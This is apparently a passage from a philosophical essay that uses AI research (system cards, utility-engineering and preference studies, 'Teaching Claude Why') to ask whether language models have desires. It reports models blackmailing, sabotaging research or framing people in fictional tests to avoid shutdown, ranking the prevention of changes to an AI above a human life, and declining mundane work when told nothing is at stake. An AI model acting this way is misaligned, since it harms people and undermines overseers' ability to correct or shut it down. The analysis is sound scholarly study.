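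### Computing 24 and writing 48

A case of the first kind appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), in which its developer, Anthropic, reports its tests of the model. During training, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It kept working out that the area was 24 cm² and then writing 48. It noticed the mistake, apologised, wrote 48 again, protested in capital letters and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer was 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

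The correct answer was 24, but the training data wrongly listed 48, so the model had received more reward for writing 48. Anthropic's researchers traced the output to a *feature*, a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a particular concept or output. This feature promoted the answer 48 and was already active while the model was processing the problem.

The model seems to resemble the radio man, since it is disposed to write 48 and does not evaluate 48 favorably. But the radio man would look for pliers if the knob came off, whereas in the published excerpts the model doesn't try other ways to get 48, such as altering the algebra to make 48 correct. It is more like the blogger who kept turning right towards a bus station that had closed. On the simplest action-based theory, the model wants to write 48, just as the woman with a stutter wants to stutter, but on the belief-guided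 version it probably doesn't.

Later evidence also suggests that thrashing is a habit or a slip. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports thrashing over things like variable names in code, and concludes that wrong labels are not always the cause. A model can apparently get stuck on any sequence it has memorised. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about 0.01% of training transcripts. The model usually recovers, but occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list.

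Timothy Schroeder's reward-learning theory doesn't clearly imply a desire here either. Reward strengthened the tendency to write 48, but on his theory a desire is what drives such learning, and this tendency is only a result of it.

The model's judgement that 48 is the wrong answer to a geometry problem also differs from the one the radio man might make. He doesn't see radios as worth turning on, though he has made no mistake about them.

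Anthropic found features for panic and frustration active in some of these episodes. Representations of emotions such as stubbornness and outrage in Mythos Preview, averaged over 40 episodes, rose when the model first wrote the wrong word and fell once it recovered. One instance of Opus 4.6 said in an interview that "feeling pulled by a force you can't control" would be a candidate for bad experience, if it had experiences.

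A model's report of an urge does not establish that it feels one. Models learn from human writing, which often describes slips and frustration, and sometimes demons. A feature can also represent panic when no one is panicking, as it presumably does when a model summarises a thriller. The panic feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress. Anthropic had also given a draft of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so the remark about being pulled may be a comment on the draft's description.

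On Smithies and Weiss's theory, someone who feels bad about the prospect of writing 48 wants not to write it. So the distress, if real, would be evidence that the model wanted to write 24, and the pull towards 48 would still be a mere disposition.

### Turning up the bridge

An earlier demonstration shows how easily researchers can change what a model writes about itself. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active when the model encountered a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a version of the model, available to the public for 24 hours, in which researchers turned this feature up. The model would advise someone who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it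 wrote one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

When Anthropic turned up a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic describes the altered model as "effectively obsessed" with the bridge. If turning up one feature can make a model describe itself as a bridge, a model's sincere-sounding description of an inner pull is weak evidence that it has one.

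The researchers played much the same part as the demon in Oddie's version of the radio man, but they didn't clearly produce a drive towards any result. The model's answers turned insistently to the bridge, whatever the question was, which is close to half of what Scanlon means by desire in the directed-attention sense. But most of the answers didn't give reasons for anything the model was trying to do.

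The demonstration is more useful as an example of method. Researchers often study a model with a *probe*, a separate program trained to read information off the model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe may find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers edit the activity and check whether the output changes as expected. If someone could find a model's representation of a result as good, they could weaken it by the same kind of editing. A model that still pursued the result just as cleverly would be a much better candidate for a bare drive than one that keeps writing 48.

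### Choices that fit a utility function

Other researchers have looked for something like machine B's utility function in models that nobody designed to have one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B" for the outcome they would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a preference.

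They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some randomness. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 2, property rights for AIs have an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1 / √1 = 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

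The fitted utilities matched the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

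Some of the fitted values were disturbing. The fit implied that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, though the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have acquired value systems in a meaningful sense.

For an interpretationist like Dennett, these patterns are some evidence of desires, since a simple ranking explains thousands of answers. They are weaker evidence on the action-based theory, because answering "A" doesn't bring anyone a parrot and the model has no reason to think it does. Mazeika and colleagues say they mainly measured *stated* preferences. The answers may be like machine C's ratings, which had no effect on where C went. If so, they are evidence of evaluation without a drive, the reverse of the radio man's condition.

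Coherent choices can't show that a drive comes with an evaluation either. Machine B's choices fit a utility function perfectly because the engineer gave it one, but it need not see anything good in radios.

The same goes for the finding that larger models tended to give lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, since Machine B would resist such a change too. Mazeika and colleagues add that this finding doesn't show present models actively resisting anyone who tries to change them.

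### When the question changes

Someone who would rather have a week's holiday than a new coat should also prefer a fortnight's holiday to the same coat. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea in *Incoherent Values?* to test the claims about coherence. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used an AI model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking these versions, they had 100 ladders of seven steps. They compared every step with 30 other statements and measured how often a model chose the ladder's statement as the steps got better.

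A model with coherent values should never choose a better step in a sequence less often than a worse one when each is compared with a third outcome. Averaged over 16 versions of various models, only 59.5% of the sequences passed this test. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same sequence directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They could tell which step was better, but did not reliably give the difference any weight when comparing the steps with a third outcome.

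The test is strict, because a whole sequence fails if a model chooses one step 50% of the time and the next 48% of the time. The models mostly chose later steps more often, so they were not answering at random. But Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more coherent. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed more often than the standard GPT-5.4, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the standard GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6% but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

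These failures count against a stable evaluation, because someone who chooses an outcome for the good in it should be at least as willing to choose more of that good. They count equally against a maximizing drive, because B would never prefer three radios to a vase and then prefer the vase to four radios.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an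 AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions where the death might occur, compared with none when it had no task.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models have different values in different settings or keep the same values and write what suits a school essay. If the models are only writing what suits the essay, their answers are weak evidence of what they favour. If their values differ between settings, an interpretationist could still attribute desires to them, but would have to say which setting each desire belonged to.

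### Saying and choosing

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from the ones they reveal in their choices. A man may say that he prefers documentaries but watch only quiz shows. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applied this distinction to twenty models from ten providers and found that the models had similar preferences. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They favoured troubleshooting and explaining concepts, and preferred well-written questions and questions from people who seemed distressed. They chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

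This is better evidence on the action-based theory than a choice between imaginary outcomes, because the model's choice determines which task it actually gets. The result about tedious tasks also fits Anthropic's observation, in the card for Opus 4.6, that the model sometimes avoided long manual counting. But avoiding tedious work doesn't show that a model is bored by it. For example, training might have rewarded quick answers and left a disposition to cut repetitive work short.

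Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's choices between tasks with the model's judgements of value. It gave the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, asked it to complete the one it preferred, and ranked the tasks by how often the model chose them. Rewording the question usually changed the ranking only moderately. But when Anthropic asked the model to pick the task that seemed most helpful, the ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the original.

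The model often chose a task other than the one it judged most helpful. In one case, it chose developing an art experience about an animal's sensory world over designing a cheap water filter. Its reasoning described the filter as more useful but the art project as "genuinely captivating". The radio man can't say anything like that about radios. On Scanlon's theory, citing something in favour of the choice is evidence of a desire, provided that the thought influenced the choice and wasn't just a plausible explanation of it.

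Anthropic also measured representations of emotion just before the model began each task. In all four Claude models it examined, preferred tasks went with stronger representations of high-arousal emotions, such as surprise or awe, but not reliably with positive emotions. In Opus 4.6, rage was one of the three emotions most closely associated with preferred tasks. If these representations were feelings, which nobody has established, they would be poor evidence of desire on Smithies and Weiss's theory, because arousal alone is neither positive nor negative. Anthropic suggests that the models prefer tasks involving difficult problems or people in trouble, and an emergency doctor's work might produce a similar mixture of emotions.

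An outside group, Eleos AI Research, tested two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview for the same system card. Among harmless tasks, the preferences the model reported only weakly predicted what it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that the model favoured difficult tasks. The unfinished versions may have differed from the final one, or the results may depend on how the questions were worded. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that how the question is asked affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences in language models, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues that found a substantial gap.

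If a model's reports don't match its choices, it might have drives that its evaluations don't explain. It could also have evaluations that guide its choices but that it doesn't report, since reports can be wrong, like those of the vain man at the newspaper stand. The mismatch shows only that reports and choices don't reliably predict each other.

Eleos found that one version of the model said it would write "corporate positivity-speak" only reluctantly. The model wrote such texts without protest when instructed to. When Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these requests, though it didn't treat other mundane tasks this way.

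This looks like a standing disposition that, like the radio man's, gives way to stronger considerations. On the belief-guided theory, the result is some evidence that the model wants to avoid writing such texts, since it changes what it does when it learns that nothing is at stake. It isn't evidence of a bare drive, because the model also calls some of the texts it is reluctant to write hollow or manipulative. To test whether that opinion affects what the model declines, Eleos could offer it equally cheerful corporate texts that were sincere and informative. If the model still declined them, its complaint about hollowness would look like a rationalization.

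### Training on actions and training on reasons

A person who refuses bribes only because her employer drilled her to push away envelopes of cash may still accept a free holiday. Someone who sees what is wrong with bribery will probably refuse both. Training that teaches a model only what to do might therefore have narrower effects than training that also teaches it why.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

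Training was more efficient with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI had no temptation to resist. Three million *tokens*, or pieces of text, of this advice improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. The advice also improved behaviour more in a separate, broader audit. Training on cases like the test could lower the test score without improving the results of such audits.

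Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating the behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best.

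The results fit the contrast between a habit and an action done for a reason. Training on near-copies of the test may have produced something like the stimulus-driven habits that Pineda-Oliva describes. Advising a user is quite different from controlling one's own behaviour, so a model that gets better at controlling its behaviour by practising giving advice has probably learned something that applies to both. On an evaluative theory of desire, what it learned could be a tendency to see blackmail as bad.

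But a drive can be broad without being evaluative, as machine B's is. The action-based theory can explain the results equally well if the advice produced a general disposition to avoid certain outcomes and the drills produced a narrow one.

The "reasons" in the training examples were also explanations addressed to a reader, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that training on written explanations changes behaviour, but not that the model later acts because of what the explanations say. The models that chose blackmail had given reasons too, often that a shutdown would stop them from achieving their assigned goal. So they were not obviously acting on a bare drive before the training, which may have replaced one set of reasons with another.

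Kutasov and colleagues provide evidence for several other explanations. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. Stories about kind AIs would then help by changing how the model predicts an AI character will act. That change needn't involve any evaluation of blackmail, since a novelist can predict that a character will behave well without caring whether the character does.

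The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal. The researchers had a model rewrite each piece of advice to follow the constitution more closely. When they skipped this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, nearly as high as with no training. So ethical advice alone wasn't enough, though the rewriting may have worked by improving the reasons. The effect of variety is harder to explain that way. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to the training conversations. The tools were useless for the tasks and gave the model no new reasons, but its behaviour on the tests improved faster.

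A more direct test would keep the action the same and change the reasons for it. Suppose a model refuses to send an engineer's private emails to his manager, saying this would violate his privacy. The researchers could add that the engineer has asked for them to be sent. If the model then sent them, but still refused when he had not agreed, its behaviour would depend on the reason it gave. If it refused every time and kept mentioning privacy, its explanation would be like machine C's ratings, perhaps accurate but with no influence on what the machine does.

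Such a test might help to explain a gap that Kutasov and colleagues found. After training on the constitution, their models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without giving the same answers when asked about its own views.
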